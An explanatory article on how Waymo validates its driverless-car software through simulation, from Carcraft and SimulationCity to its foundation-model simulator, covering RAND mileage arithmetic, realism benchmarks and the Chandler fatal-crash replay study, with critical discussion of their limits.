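# Dmitri Dolgov on simulation as a test of Waymo's driverless cars

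## Why Waymo tests its cars in simulation

Waymo, which grew out of a Google project, runs taxis with no human driver in the car. In 2026 it was giving about half a million rides a week. Before a new version of the driving software goes on the road, Waymo's engineers run it in simulation, a virtual world where a computer supplies the streets, traffic and pedestrians. Dmitri Dolgov, the company's co-chief executive, has long held that nobody can judge a driverless car ready without simulation on a very large scale.

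Dolgov began working on driverless cars as a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, where he joined the university's team for the 2007 Urban Challenge. In this competition, DARPA, the US military's research agency, had driverless cars drive among human drivers in a mock town on an abandoned air base. Dolgov worked on the software for navigating parking lots, and Stanford finished second. In 2009 he and about a dozen others started Google's self-driving project, which became Waymo at the end of 2016. He was chief technology officer by the time of the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Dmitri Dolgov* (2020), and he has led the company since 2021, according to Cheeky Pint, a podcast he appeared on in 2026.

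### The validation problem

Waymo uses the name Waymo Driver for its complete driving system of sensors, computer and software, excluding the car itself. Engineers keep changing the software, and each time they have to decide whether the new version is good enough to release. Dolgov described the difficulty in a 2024 interview with David George of the investment firm a16z, titled *Building the World's Most Trusted Driver*. A company can't put an untried version on public roads and "see what happens", so it has to test in simulation. Recordings from earlier drives are available for this, but they show what happened around an older version, and the new one will drive differently.

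Simulation lets Waymo test revised software on a situation that a real car handled badly. The Atlantic's *Inside Waymo's Secret World for Training Self-Driving Cars* (2017), the first press account of Waymo's simulator, describes a car that began to turn left at a complicated four-way stop in Mountain View, California, then stopped in the road when a bicycle approached. Engineers changed the software to yield correctly and ran the new version on the same scene. The simulated car kept going, and a dashed box on the screen marked where the real car had been.

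The simplest way to run such a test is log replay, in which the new software drives and all the other road users repeat what they did on the recording. This works until the simulated car leaves the real car's path. If the cyclist had steered around the stopped car, the cyclist would do the same in the replay even though the car was no longer there, and might ride into its new position. The test would then show a collision that a real cyclist would have avoided. The error can also make the software look safer than it is. If an oncoming driver had slowed down because Waymo's car was blocking the junction, that driver would slow down again in the replay and leave the new version a gap it would not have had on the road. Engineers can learn less from the recording the more the new version differs from the old one.

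In closed-loop simulation, the software's action at each moment changes the scene, models of the cyclist and the other drivers respond, and the software has to deal with the result. Waymo's *Off road, but not offline* (2020) describes road users that react to the car's new position, and synthetic sensor data showing what the car would detect from there. The company's later *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls log replay "open-loop simulation" and compares it to stepping into a video whose traffic doesn't react to the viewer.

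The drawback of closed-loop simulation is that its value as a test depends on how realistic the simulated road users are. In a log replay, the cyclist does what a real cyclist once did. A closed-loop simulation puts a model in the cyclist's place, and if the model always gives way, the test will miss unsafe driving by the software.

Dolgov makes a similar argument about training. On Cheeky Pint, he said that software that has only observed and imitated human drivers can drive well in ordinary conditions but falls short in rare cases. To improve further, it has to act and be rewarded or penalized for the consequences, which requires a realistic simulator.

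### The rare-event arithmetic

Waymo could in principle test each new version on real roads instead, with a trained person ready to take over, but it would need to drive a great many miles to establish whether the version was safe, because fatal crashes are very rare per mile. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far a fleet would have to drive.

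In 2013, the US had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven. If *F* is the death rate per mile, the chance of driving *n* miles without a death is (1 − *F*)ⁿ, which is almost exactly e^(−*Fn*) when *F* is this small. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars are no deadlier than human drivers, they must drive far enough without a death that cars exactly as deadly as human drivers would have at most a 5% chance of doing the same. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, that distance is about 3/*F*, or 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need twelve and a half years to cover it. If one death occurs along the way, the same reasoning raises the requirement to about 435 million miles.

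Showing that the car is better than human drivers takes far longer, because the test must then separate two small rates that chance keeps blurring. Suppose the car's true death rate is 20% below the human one, or 0.872 per 100 million miles. Over 5 billion miles the human rate implies about 54 deaths and the car's rate about 43. A count of 43 varies by chance by roughly its square root, between six and seven, and a test at 95% confidence asks for a gap of 1.645 times that, which is about 11. So 5 billion miles only just suffices, and even then a fleet that really was 20% better would fail the test half the time. If *H* is the human rate and *λ* the car's, the distance that gives an 80% chance of detecting the improvement is

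*n* = *λ* × [(1.645 + 0.842) / (*H* − *λ*)]²

which comes to more than 11 billion miles here, or 518 years for the same hundred cars. The gap between the rates enters as a square, so small improvements are hopeless to prove this way: for one of 5%, Kalra and Paddock calculate 215 billion miles.

Waymo's fleet has since outgrown their hundred cars. Dolgov put it at about 3,000 on Cheeky Pint, driving over 4 million miles a week with no human driver. At 4 million a week, 275 million miles is about sixteen months of driving, but 11 billion is still more than fifty years. Injuries are much more common than deaths, and there the sums are manageable: 161 million miles would be enough to show a 20% improvement on the reported injury rate, and Waymo's fleet has passed that distance. (These benchmarks average over all American roads and all vehicles, motorcycles included, so they are only a rough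 match for taxis in selected cities.)

A large fleet doesn't solve Dolgov's problem, though. It drove most of its miles with earlier versions of the software, and Waymo has to decide whether to release a new version before that version has much of a driving record.

One contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 exchange on a mailing list about system safety, reasonably objects that the RAND calculation ignores everything about a car except its accident-free miles. The contributor argues that nobody would put a car on the road without already having good reason to think it safe, and that the calculation should treat road driving as adding to that confidence. But they grant that strong claims are still hard to prove, and that the final confidence depends heavily on the initial confidence. If this is right, it seems to make simulation more important, since much of the initial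 confidence has to come from it. Kalra and Paddock themselves list simulation among the methods that should supplement road testing, and warn that even with all of them, some uncertainty about safety will remain when the cars go into service.

### Carcraft

Waymo's simulator in those years was called Carcraft, a play on the video game *World of Warcraft*. According to The Atlantic, the engineer James Stout first built it to play back scenes from the road. The team mainly wanted to know what the car would have done in awkward moments when the human driver had taken over. They began turning such moments into reusable scenarios, and the program grew until it held models of whole cities.

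One scenario began with a multi-lane roundabout in Austin, Texas, that the car had trouble with. Waymo built a similar roundabout at Castle, its test site on a former air base in California, and had employees drive around it and cut in front of the car. Waymo then loaded the recordings into Carcraft, its simulator, where engineers could turn a single cut-in into thousands of variations, a technique they called "fuzzing". For a four-way stop, an engineer set plausible ranges for when each car, cyclist and pedestrian arrived, how fast they moved and how long they waited, and the program ran the combinations. One such stop produced 800 scenarios. The engineers then searched the results for problems, such as a car that got stuck, hesitated too long or braked outside the acceptable range.

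By 2017 some 25,000 virtual cars were driving a combined 8 million miles a day through models of Austin, Mountain View and Phoenix in Carcraft, Waymo's simulator. In most of these runs, engineers skipped the raw sensor data and told the software that a pedestrian was at a given spot, so the runs could not reveal a mistake in recognising the pedestrian. The Atlantic claimed that for the software, deciding in Carcraft was "the same" as deciding in the real world, but at best that was true of the part that plans the car's movements.

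Dolgov, then vice-president of engineering, gave the magazine three reasons for testing in simulation. Waymo could cover many more miles than a physical fleet could drive, concentrate on difficult encounters, and change the software and check the result in minutes rather than the weeks it had once taken. Asked about oil slicks and burst tyres, he said that Waymo could simulate them, but that some of those problems might be better value to test on a physical track.

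In the Lex Fridman Podcast interview three years later, Dolgov emphasized releases. He named evaluation and deployment as one of three dimensions along which Waymo had to grow, alongside the core technology and the commercial operation. Waymo wanted a process, including simulation, that let it release new versions regularly and with confidence without heavily burdening its engineers each time. He also described a cyclist near Phoenix who fell from the sidewalk into the path of a Waymo car on a 45-mile-per-hour road. A test driver was at the wheel and avoided her by steering and braking hard. Engineers later simulated what the software would have done, and Dolgov said it did exactly the same. This is a single case, reported by the company's own technology chief. It is also fairly favourable for a rerun, because a person in the middle of a fall can do little in response to the car, so the recording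 of her movements stays usable. Recordings of the surrounding traffic may not, because other drivers can react to what the car does.

### What the mileage totals mean

Waymo and its executives have often quoted how many miles the Waymo Driver's software has driven in simulation. The Atlantic reported 2.5 billion simulated miles for 2016, compared with just over 3 million on public roads. The road figure may be a running total, since Kalra and Paddock put the total from 2009 to 2015 at about 1.3 million. The daily rate is also uncertain. Waymo (2017) said that 25,000 virtual cars drove up to 8 million miles a day, while Consumer Reports, citing company officials, reported 10 million for the same number of cars.

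By July 2019 Waymo had driven 10 billion miles in simulation and 10 million real miles. In April 2020 it reported over 15 billion simulated miles and over 20 million real ones, and said it was simulating about 20 million miles a day. The simulated figures are consistent, since nine months at slightly under that rate would add 5 billion miles.

After 2020, Waymo's figures for simulated miles become too vague to track. Dolgov told George in August 2024 that Waymo had driven "tens of billions" of miles in simulation and tens of millions on the road, including more than 15 million with no human driver in the car. When Waymo (2026) announced a new simulator in February 2026, it mentioned only "billions" of simulated miles, alongside nearly 200 million driverless miles. The company's August 2026 post again uses "tens of billions", in a sentence about how much driving its automated grading system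 examines each week. That could be a weekly figure, which would mean the pace has risen more than a hundredfold since 2020, or a running total no higher than the one Dolgov gave two years earlier.

The RAND formula would not work even with an exact total of simulated miles, because it assumes that the test miles are a fair sample of the driving the car will do. Simulated miles are not a fair sample, because engineers choose them for being "interesting", the word Waymo's staff used in 2017, and might run one tricky stretch of road hundreds of thousands of times in a day.

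Suppose a dangerous cut-in happens once in 10,000 miles of real driving, the simulator stages one every mile, and the software crashes in one cut-in out of a thousand. It will crash once per 1,000 simulated miles and once per 10 million real ones. Converting the first rate to the second requires knowing how often cut-ins happen on real roads, and Dolgov counts that knowledge among the requirements for a good simulator. Without it, the crash rate per simulated mile depends as much on the choice of scenarios as on how well the software drives, and the total number of simulated miles measures testing effort rather than safety.

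Selecting which situations to test helps find faults. Huei Peng, director of the University of Michigan's Mcity vehicle laboratory, told The Atlantic that testers can make a thousand miles as useful as a million by cutting out the boring parts of driving. But the last of Waymo's ten lessons is that nothing can replace experience with no human in the car, because such driving brings up new situations that simulations "might unconsciously smooth over".

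## What makes a simulator realistic enough to trust

Dolgov has publicly described what makes a good simulator at least twice. In a 2019 talk he named fidelity and scale. By fidelity he meant how well the simulator behaves and how closely it represents what the car will meet on real roads, "not how good it looks", according to Leftlane News' *Waymo reaches 10 million real-world miles, 10 billion in simulation*. Waymo had just announced its mileage total, but Adrian Macneil, director of engineering at General Motors' driverless-car company Cruise, said that what counted was the range of environments the miles covered, in remarks carried by International Business Times' *Why It Matters That Waymo Just Passed 10 Billion Simulated Autonomous Miles*. Dolgov's definition of fidelity already includes much of this point.

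By his 2024 interview with George, Dolgov had divided fidelity into three requirements. The simulated sensor data must be realistic, the other road users must behave as real ones do, and engineers must know how the rates of simulated events compare with those in the physical world. A simulator that meets only two of these requirements can still give engineers misleading results.

Suppose simulated pedestrians walk naturally and cross the road as often as real ones, but simulated rain interferes too little with lidar, the sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. The software will then detect pedestrians from farther away than it could on a real wet street, so it will always seem to have time to stop. Or suppose the sensor data and the frequency of merges are realistic, but simulated drivers always give way. Software that merges too aggressively will then pass the test.

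Errors in how often things happen are harder to see, because each scene can look right. If a simulator has far too many distracted drivers following close behind, engineers comparing two versions of the driving software may choose the one that brakes gently, because it avoids being hit from behind. The version that brakes hard for pedestrians might do less harm on real roads.

### Correcting for how often events happen

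If a simulator produces rare events too often, engineers can correct the crash rate afterwards, provided they know how often those events happen on real roads. The numbers below are an illustration, not Waymo's published method.

Engineers simulate 10,000 encounters in which another car follows closely behind. The following driver is distracted in 1 run in 10, but in only 1 real encounter in 1,000. Fifty of the distracted runs end in a crash, and none of the others do. The raw crash rate is 50 in 10,000, or 0.5%. To correct it, the engineers multiply each crash by the ratio of the real frequency to the simulated one:

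weight = (1/1,000) / (1/10) = 0.01

The 50 crashes then count as half a crash, and the estimated rate falls to 0.005%, or one crash in 20,000 encounters. If the engineers had simulated distracted drivers at their real frequency, 10,000 runs would have included only about ten, and more likely than not there would have been no crashes.

The weight is only as accurate as the real-world frequency it is based on. If drivers are actually distracted in 1 encounter in 200, the weight should be 0.05 and the crash rate is 0.025%, so the first estimate was five times too low. Running more simulations won't fix this, because it reduces only random error. With 50 crashes, that error is about 14%, and a hundred times as many runs would cut it to 1.4%, but the estimate would still be wrong by a factor of five. Simulation on Dolgov's scale is therefore useful only once the simulator matches real driving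 closely enough.

The frequency of events also varies from place to place. In a 2021 interview, Scale AI's *Data-Driven AI for Autonomous Vehicles With Dmitri Dolgov of Waymo*, Dolgov said that cars often meet crowds of pedestrians in San Francisco, while in Phoenix they meet them mainly at places like shopping malls and schools. Weights measured in Phoenix would therefore be wrong for San Francisco. He doubted that it made sense to talk about a distribution for the strangest events, such as a motorcycle that came down the road at 70 miles an hour some time after its rider had fallen off. A simulator can show whether the software handles such an event, but nobody can say how much the result should count in an overall crash rate.

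### SimulationCity

In July 2021 Waymo announced a simulator called SimulationCity, which it hoped would be realistic statistically as well as in its sensor data and behaviour. The announcement, *Simulation City*, does not carry Dolgov's name or mention Carcraft. Waymo presented SimulationCity as an addition to its evaluation tools, and its engineers still used short scenes from recorded drives to test single skills, such as edging around a double-parked car.

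SimulationCity generates whole trips, such as a 20-minute taxi ride across San Francisco or an 11-hour truck journey from Phoenix to Dallas. (Waymo was developing driverless trucks at the time.) This lets engineers measure things a short scene can't show, including how long the trip takes, how much energy it uses and how far a passenger has to walk to the car. It should also help them get right how often events happen, because a full trip includes the dull stretches that engineers leave out when they pick scenes by hand.

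For its simulator, Waymo drew on its more than 20 million miles of autonomous driving, crash data from the US road safety agency NHTSA, and naturalistic driving studies, in which researchers record ordinary people driving their own cars. The outside data probably matters most for crashes and inattentive driving, because a company's own recordings contain few examples of either. To simulate a drive through spring showers in Detroit at sunset, the simulator reproduces raindrops on the sensors, fading light and sun glare.

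SimulationCity sets the behavior of other road users by drawing at random from distributions based on real driving. Waymo gave the example of a tailgater at an intersection, who brakes in time in most draws but in some is distracted and does not. Waymo said that as it simulates more variations of a scene, the distribution of simulated outcomes begins to converge with the one it observes on real roads.

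This convergence would be good evidence of realism if Waymo had published the figures. But the post doesn't list the outcomes compared or give any measure of how close they came, and neither do Waymo's announcements of its later simulators in December 2025 and February 2026. Running more variations brings the results closer to whatever the simulator's own models imply, which won't match real outcomes if those models are wrong. The comparison is also weakest for the outcomes that matter most, since there are few real crashes to compare with.

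Waymo also uses SimulationCity to prepare for new cities. Engineers can load a map of a place where the car has never driven and combine data from Waymo's earlier driving with other data to estimate how people there might behave. But nobody has yet checked the estimated frequencies of those behaviors against local driving.

### One model for the driver, the simulator and the critic

Waymo has since moved to simulators generated largely by neural networks. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (December 2025) describes their design, which starts with a single large network, the Waymo Foundation Model. One part combines camera, lidar and radar data into a description of the scene. Another, which Waymo trained using Google's Gemini, interprets unusual situations such as a vehicle on fire. A third predicts what other road users will do and generates paths for the car.

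Waymo then adapts the foundation model to three jobs. The Driver (here only the driving models, not the sensors and computer) drives the car, the Simulator produces the virtual world, and the Critic finds and grades good and bad driving. Dolgov explained on Cheeky Pint in March 2026 why one model can serve all three. Driving past a cyclist requires predicting what the cyclist might do, simulating the cyclist requires picking one of those possibilities and playing it out, and grading the driving requires telling good possible outcomes from bad ones.

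The adapted models are too large to run in a car or over hundreds of millions of simulated miles. Waymo therefore uses them as "teachers" and trains smaller "student" models to imitate them, a technique called distillation. Dolgov told George that training a huge model and distilling it works much better than training a small one directly.

On Cheeky Pint, Dolgov also argued against a design that turns raw pixels into a path for the car with no intermediate step that engineers can inspect. To test such software, a simulator has to generate all the images for every moment of every drive, which he called incredibly inefficient. Waymo's models also produce a structured description of the scene, with objects, roads, signs and speed limits. Engineers can run many simulations on that description alone, and can use it to check the car's plans and define good driving. Asked whether this was simply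 easier than producing a pixel-perfect world, Dolgov said you need both.

Dolgov has described a Waymo car in San Francisco that slowed for a pedestrian hidden behind a bus. Engineers found that the lidar had picked up faint reflections of the person's moving feet from underneath the bus. A simulator that worked only with a list of objects could not test whether the software can detect a pedestrian from a few noisy reflections, because the list would already either include the pedestrian or leave them out.

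The Waymo World Model, announced in February 2026, supplies realistic sensor data of this kind. Waymo built it on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind system that learned from a very large collection of videos and generates interactive 3D scenes. Waymo trained Genie 3 further to produce lidar data as well as camera images. (Google DeepMind has since introduced a successor, described in *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026).) Engineers can control a scene by changing the car's path, rearranging the road and the other road users, or typing a description of the weather or time of day. They can also turn a dashcam video into a simulation of what Waymo's sensors would have recorded. A variant that needs less computing power runs longer scenes.

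Waymo claims its World Model has a particular advantage when the simulated car leaves the route of a recorded drive. Methods that only reconstruct the recorded scene break down there, because the cameras never recorded the street from the new position. The World Model fills in what is missing, which keeps the picture consistent, but the parts it generates may be plausible without being correct.

The company's demonstrations included a tornado, an elephant and a person in a T-rex costume. These are useful for checking that the software responds sensibly to something new. They are less useful for Dolgov's other two requirements, because a model can learn from videos what an elephant looks like, but probably much less about how one reacts to an approaching taxi, and nobody knows how often a taxi will encounter one. Dolgov had asked George what to do with a totally crazy simulated event if its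 real rate is unknown.

Another demonstration showed a flooded cul-de-sac with furniture floating in it. In May 2026 Waymo recalled about 3,800 robotaxis because some could not avoid flooded parts of the road, and in late June it recalled 3,871 because some might drive into closed construction zones on freeways. DoNews' *世界模型在自动驾驶应用，为什么卡在施工道路？* (2026), a Chinese trade-press article on why such simulators had not prevented these failures, warns against blaming only the world model. A car may enter a construction zone because it failed to recognise the closure, or because it recognised it but prioritised avoiding something else. This seems right. The recalls show that being able to simulate a flood isn't enough to know that the car can handle one, but we can't tell from them whether the simulated floods were unrealistic, too few or never used to test the relevant software.

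### Measuring realism

Waymo's researchers have published a way to measure one part of realism, the behaviour of other road users. In *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge*, Montali, Lambert and colleagues (2023) set up a public competition for models that simulate traffic. Each model receives 1.1 seconds of recorded traffic and has to simulate the next eight seconds 32 times, for up to 128 vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians.

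The organisers compare the 32 simulated futures with what really happened, using nine measurements. Four describe how a road user moves, such as speed and acceleration. Three describe relations with others, including collisions and the distance to the nearest object, and two describe position relative to the edge of the road. For each measurement the organisers make a histogram of the simulated values and look up the probability *p* that it gives to the real value *x* at each moment *t*. Over *T* moments, the score for a measurement such as speed is

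*m* = exp[(1/*T*) Σ log *p*(*x*ₜ)]

which is the geometric mean of those probabilities. The overall score is a weighted average between 0 and 1, in which collisions and leaving the road count double. A model does well if real road users did what its simulated ones often do.

Even an exact copy of the real recording scored only 0.722 in 2023, because the histogram pools all eight seconds. The speeds of a car that accelerates steadily fall into many bars, so each speed gets a modest probability. The best model scored 0.645, and simulated road users that kept their last speed and direction scored 0.287.

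Later scores are higher, but they are measured on a different scale. In the 2025 results listed in *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026), the best model scores nearly 0.79, more than a perfect copy scored on the old scale. The score for road users that keep a constant velocity has also risen, to 0.3985, though they are almost certainly no more realistic than before. *RLFTSim* (2026), which compares models from different years, explains that the organisers had added traffic-light violations to the score. *RLFTSim* also uses the realism score as the reward in training. Training on the score is a reasonable way to improve a model, but it makes a high score weaker evidence of realism.

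A simulator can also score moderately well despite serious faults. SUMO, a traffic simulator that moves cars by hand-written rules, scored 0.653 on the 2024 version of the challenge in *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025), although Montali and colleagues consider rule-based drivers too accommodating. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), the model with the highest realism score, 0.755, collided more often than models that scored about 0.725. The challenge also scores only selected road users in each scene, so *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026) adds a separate check for collisions and traffic violations by all moving road users.

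The challenge doesn't test two of Dolgov's three requirements. It uses the positions of objects and no sensor data. Since every test begins from a recorded scene, it also can't show whether a simulator produces dangerous scenes too often or too rarely. In the 2023 version, nobody could appear after the start, so a simulation couldn't include a child stepping out from behind a parked van. Montali and colleagues acknowledge that their data contains few close calls or crashes. They also warn that designing models to avoid collisions, as several entrants did, may amount to "trimming the tail", because real traffic includes distracted drivers. A method that discards simulated futures ending in a crash may discard crashes that the driverless car caused.

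Waabi, another developer of driverless vehicles, compares how its vehicle drives in matched real and simulated runs. In *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026), its chief executive, Raquel Urtasun, gave Axios a "realism score" of 99.7%. This is closer to what an engineer wants to know, since it concerns the behaviour of the system under test. But it is Waabi's own measure, and each simulated run needs a matching real drive, so the comparison can't cover most crashes. Waymo told Axios that its world model has the highest realism to date on internal benchmarks, but gave no score.

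### Shared blind spots

If the Driver, the Simulator and the Critic all come from one foundation model, they may all be wrong about the same things. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon who works on the safety of driverless cars, described the worry about synthetic data to Axios: "AI talking to AI. Where's the ground truth?" Missy Cummings, a robotics professor at George Mason University and former adviser to NHTSA, called it "the ultimate in hubris" to use simulated data both to build world models and to validate them.

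Suppose the foundation model has not properly learned that a child may follow a ball into the road. The Driver doesn't slow down when a ball appears, the Simulator rarely sends a child after it, and the Critic doesn't flag the car's speed, so the car passes every test. Two checks that each miss one fault in 100 will together miss only one in 10,000 if they are independent, but one in 100 if, as here, they miss the same faults.

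The three teachers can make different errors despite their common origin, because Waymo trains them for different tasks. Engineers can also place a child in the scene by hand, so the objection is strongest for hazards that nobody has thought of and for small errors in how simulated people react. Still, Waymo presented the Critic in August 2026 as the safeguard against the Driver "grading its own homework", and a critic adapted from the same model is a weaker safeguard than that description suggests.

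Waymo could give several better answers. One is that the structured description of a scene allows some checks that need no learned judgment. It includes the position of every simulated object, so a program can calculate whether two of them collided or whether the software missed a pedestrian. These checks catch mistakes in the scenes that the Simulator produces, but they can't show that a scene is missing.

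On the road, a separate validation layer checks each path the Driver proposes and can reject it. Waymo says this layer is also based on AI and applies limits from physics and traffic law. It is unclear how independent the layer is. In the December 2025 description of the foundation model, the part that generates the car's path also produces signals for validating it. If the layer relies on those signals, an error in the shared model could affect both the path and the check on it. A limit based on physics also would not help with a child whom the software has neither detected nor predicted.

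Fresh road data is the strongest check on a simulator's realism, because how real children behave doesn't depend on what the model has learned. Waymo describes a loop in which the Critic flags poor driving on trips with no human driver, engineers generate better alternatives for training, and the Simulator tests the result before release. The Critic could miss the same events that the Driver mishandled, but people will usually learn of crashes without it.

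Of these answers, only the road driving has published results behind it. Waymo told Axios that its own peer-reviewed research showed a tenfold reduction in crashes causing serious injury or worse over 127 million rider-only miles. That result measures the whole system, and the cars could achieve it even if the Simulator and the Critic shared many of the Driver's errors. Waymo has described the design of the structured checks and the validation layer but given no figures on how many faults they catch. A more direct test would be to count how often the Simulator had produced, and the Critic had flagged, the faults that led to the 2026 recalls before those faults occurred on the road.

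## The replay of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona

A simulator that generates its own crashes must produce them at the right frequency, which is hard for events as rare as fatal crashes. Waymo's researchers avoided part of this problem by starting from real crashes. In *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021) collected ten years of fatal crashes from Chandler, a city near Phoenix where Waymo was running its driverless taxis. They then ran counterfactual simulations, which repeat a crash with one participant replaced, in this case a human driver by the Waymo Driver.

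All six authors worked for Waymo, and Dolgov wasn't among them. Trent Victor, an author and then Waymo's director of safety research, presented the findings to the public.

### From 107 crashes to 91 simulations

Chandler had 107 fatal crashes from 2008 to 2017. The researchers asked the state and the police for reports, photographs, witness statements and data from the cars' recorders, and received usable material on 92. They dropped one more because the road had changed too much since the crash.

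For each of the remaining 91 crashes, the researchers looked at the first impact and gave the road users in it one of two roles. The initiator began the sequence with an unexpected action, such as turning left in front of oncoming traffic. The responder had to react, like the oncoming driver in that example. The roles are not findings of fault. The researchers identified 90 initiators and 76 responders.

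The Waymo Driver could not sensibly replace every road user in these crashes. The researchers excluded 29 motorcyclists, 17 pedestrians, 4 cyclists, 4 heavy vehicles and 2 vehicles with trailers, though these could still appear in the simulations as the other party. They also excluded 19 vehicles because the speed limit was above 45 miles per hour or because Waymo had no suitable map. That left 91 vehicles (by coincidence, also the number of usable crashes) in 72 crashes, with 52 initiators and 39 responders. In 19 crashes both vehicles qualified, and the researchers replaced them one at a time.

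The resulting set includes nearly all the fatal crashes in which the Waymo Driver could have replaced a driver, given its operating domain at the time. None happened on fast roads, and the road was dry in every crash for which police recorded the surface condition.

### Putting the Waymo Driver on a collision course

An outside engineering firm reconstructed the crashes, working out each vehicle's path and speed and, where possible, the timing of the traffic lights. The firm's staff didn't know what the reconstructions were for or that Waymo would use them, so they had no reason to favour the company.

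The researchers then chose the simulated car's starting point so that it would not avoid a crash merely through lucky timing. Suppose a driver going 20 miles per hour over the limit hit a car that had run a stop sign. The Waymo Driver keeps to the limit, so from the same starting point it would reach the junction after the other car had gone. To prevent this, the researchers extended both vehicles' paths as if neither driver had braked or swerved, and timed the Waymo Driver's approach so that it would hit the other vehicle if neither reacted. They started it far enough back that its sensors could not yet detect the other vehicle, and let it drive normally from there.

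Some initiators needed a different method. For a driver who had run a red light, the researchers planned the approach as if the light were green, then turned it red for the actual run. For a car that had drifted off the road, they matched the time and place of the drift.

The other road user kept to the reconstructed path and never reacted, even if the real person had braked. In this respect the study is like a log replay. The lack of reactions probably makes the test harder overall, because real drivers often brake or swerve before a crash. But it also leaves out unhelpful reactions, such as when a driver halfway through a left turn sees the oncoming car slow down and stops in its path.

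The researchers ran each case five times and kept the worst result. If they didn't know when a light had turned amber, they tried the possible times in half-second steps and again reported the worst.

### Results

The Waymo Driver avoided all 52 crashes in the initiator's role. In the responder's role, it avoided 32 of 39, made 4 less severe and left 3 unchanged. In all 3 unchanged crashes, another vehicle hit it from behind.

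| Type of crash | Initiator runs, all avoided | Responder runs | Responder crashes avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection | 36 | 21 | 17 (other 4 less severe) |
| Pedestrian | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Single vehicle | 6 | none | none |
| Rear-end | 2 | 3 | 0 (all unchanged) |
| Cyclist | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Head-on | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 52 | 39 | 32 |

The researchers counted a manoeuvre as urgent if the car braked harder than 0.5 g or turned faster than 8.3 degrees per second. The Waymo Driver made no urgent manoeuvres in the initiator runs. It avoided 32 responder crashes, 20 of them without an urgent manoeuvre. In those 20 it used conflict avoidance, such as slowing gradually when another car seemed unlikely to stop. The other 12 required collision avoidance, meaning hard braking or steering.

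Apart from the rear-end crashes, Waymo's simulated car did worst when another vehicle turned left across its path. It avoided the crash in five of the nine responder runs where this happened.

In one of the other four, the human driver had hit the turning car at 51 miles per hour. With the Waymo Driver in that role, the impact speed fell to 29. The risk of a serious injury, estimated with a statistical model of injuries in past crashes, was 29% for the original crash and 12% for the simulated one. Since the study includes no roads with a limit above 45, the human driver was speeding, and at least 6 of the 22 miles per hour of reduction came from obeying the limit. The rest depends heavily on when the car began to brake. If the Waymo Driver was doing 45 and braked at 0.8 g, braking a quarter of a second later would have raised the impact speed from 29 to about 35.

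We can't tell from these figures whether the person who died would have survived. The model gave only a 29% risk of serious injury for a crash that killed someone, because it describes typical crashes at a given speed and doesn't account for everything that made this one fatal.

### How much the results prove

The software avoided all 52 crashes in the initiator role, but many of them were easy to avoid. In 23, the human had run a red light, drifted out of the lane or lost control of the car. Software that stops at red lights and stays in its lane will avoid such crashes almost by definition unless something malfunctions, and the study didn't simulate malfunctions. Another 23 involved a left turn across traffic, which is a better test because the software had to judge whether a gap was long enough.

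The choice of cases also favours any replacement for the human drivers, because the researchers selected only crashes. Such a study can identify crashes that the software would have avoided, but not those it would have caused on trips that people completed safely. Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge that an automated system may fail in ways that people don't, and that other drivers may misread its intentions. A collection of human crashes is unlikely to reveal problems like the flooded roads and closed construction zones behind Waymo's 2026 recalls.

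Scanlon and colleagues give no margin of error for the responder cases. If we treat the 39 cases as a random sample of similar future crashes, a standard calculation that is not in their paper (the Wilson interval) gives a 95% range of about 67% to 91% for the share avoided. This range covers only chance variation in which crashes occurred in Chandler in those years, and it assumes that the simulator got all 39 outcomes right.

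There are good reasons to doubt that assumption, and the researchers list most of them. They used a single reconstruction of each crash, although police records often leave speeds and positions uncertain. The reconstructions mostly left out other traffic, which might have blocked the sensors' view or occupied the lane that the car swerved into. The simulated sensors performed at their average level, so the study didn't test what would happen when they performed worse. Some of the avoided intersection crashes were near misses that small changes could have turned into collisions. Small changes might also have let the car avoid some of the crashes that it only made less severe. The five runs per case hardly differed, but this is weak reassurance because they all started from the same reconstruction.

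Scanlon and colleagues therefore warn against reading their results as a full estimate of the Waymo Driver's effect on safety. The press was less careful. Claims Journal's *Alphabet's Waymo Says Its Tech Would Avoid Fatal Human Crashes* (2021) at least attributed the claim to the company and noted that the paper was not an independent assessment. The Verge, as quoted in Slashdot's *Waymo Simulated Real-World Crashes To Prove Its Self-Driving Cars Can Prevent Deaths*, reported that replacing either vehicle in a two-car crash "would nearly eliminate all deaths". The study estimated collisions and the risk of serious injury, not deaths, partly because the researchers considered the risk of death too hard to model.

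In its post *Replaying real life*, Waymo also went somewhat further than the paper, writing that the car avoided responder crashes smoothly, with no urgent manoeuvre, in "the vast majority of events". It did so in 20 of the 32 responder crashes it avoided, or 62.5%. Waymo did describe the results in the post as early and as one of many indicators of performance.

The lack of independence seems to me a moderate concern for the reconstructions, which the outside firm produced blind, and a larger one for the steps that followed. Waymo's staff set the selection rules, ran Waymo's simulator and graded the outcomes.

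### An attentive driver as the benchmark

Beating the original drivers is also a low standard, because the police had reported many of them as impaired, and others may have been distracted or drowsy. In 2022 Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues used a higher standard in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*. They compared the Waymo Driver with the NIEON model, which simulates a human driver who is not impaired and always has their eyes on the conflict. They say that no real driver is so consistent.

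One part of the model estimates when the driver reacts. The driver starts with an expectation, for example that an oncoming car will wait before turning, and abandons it as evidence against it builds up. Waymo (2022) explained that the driver reacts quickly to a sudden surprise and more slowly when the situation develops gradually. Waymo fitted these response times to recordings of real driving, including crashes and near-crashes. The other part determines what the driver does. The simulated driver brakes at up to 8.3 metres per second squared, or about 0.85 g, and may also swerve left or right.

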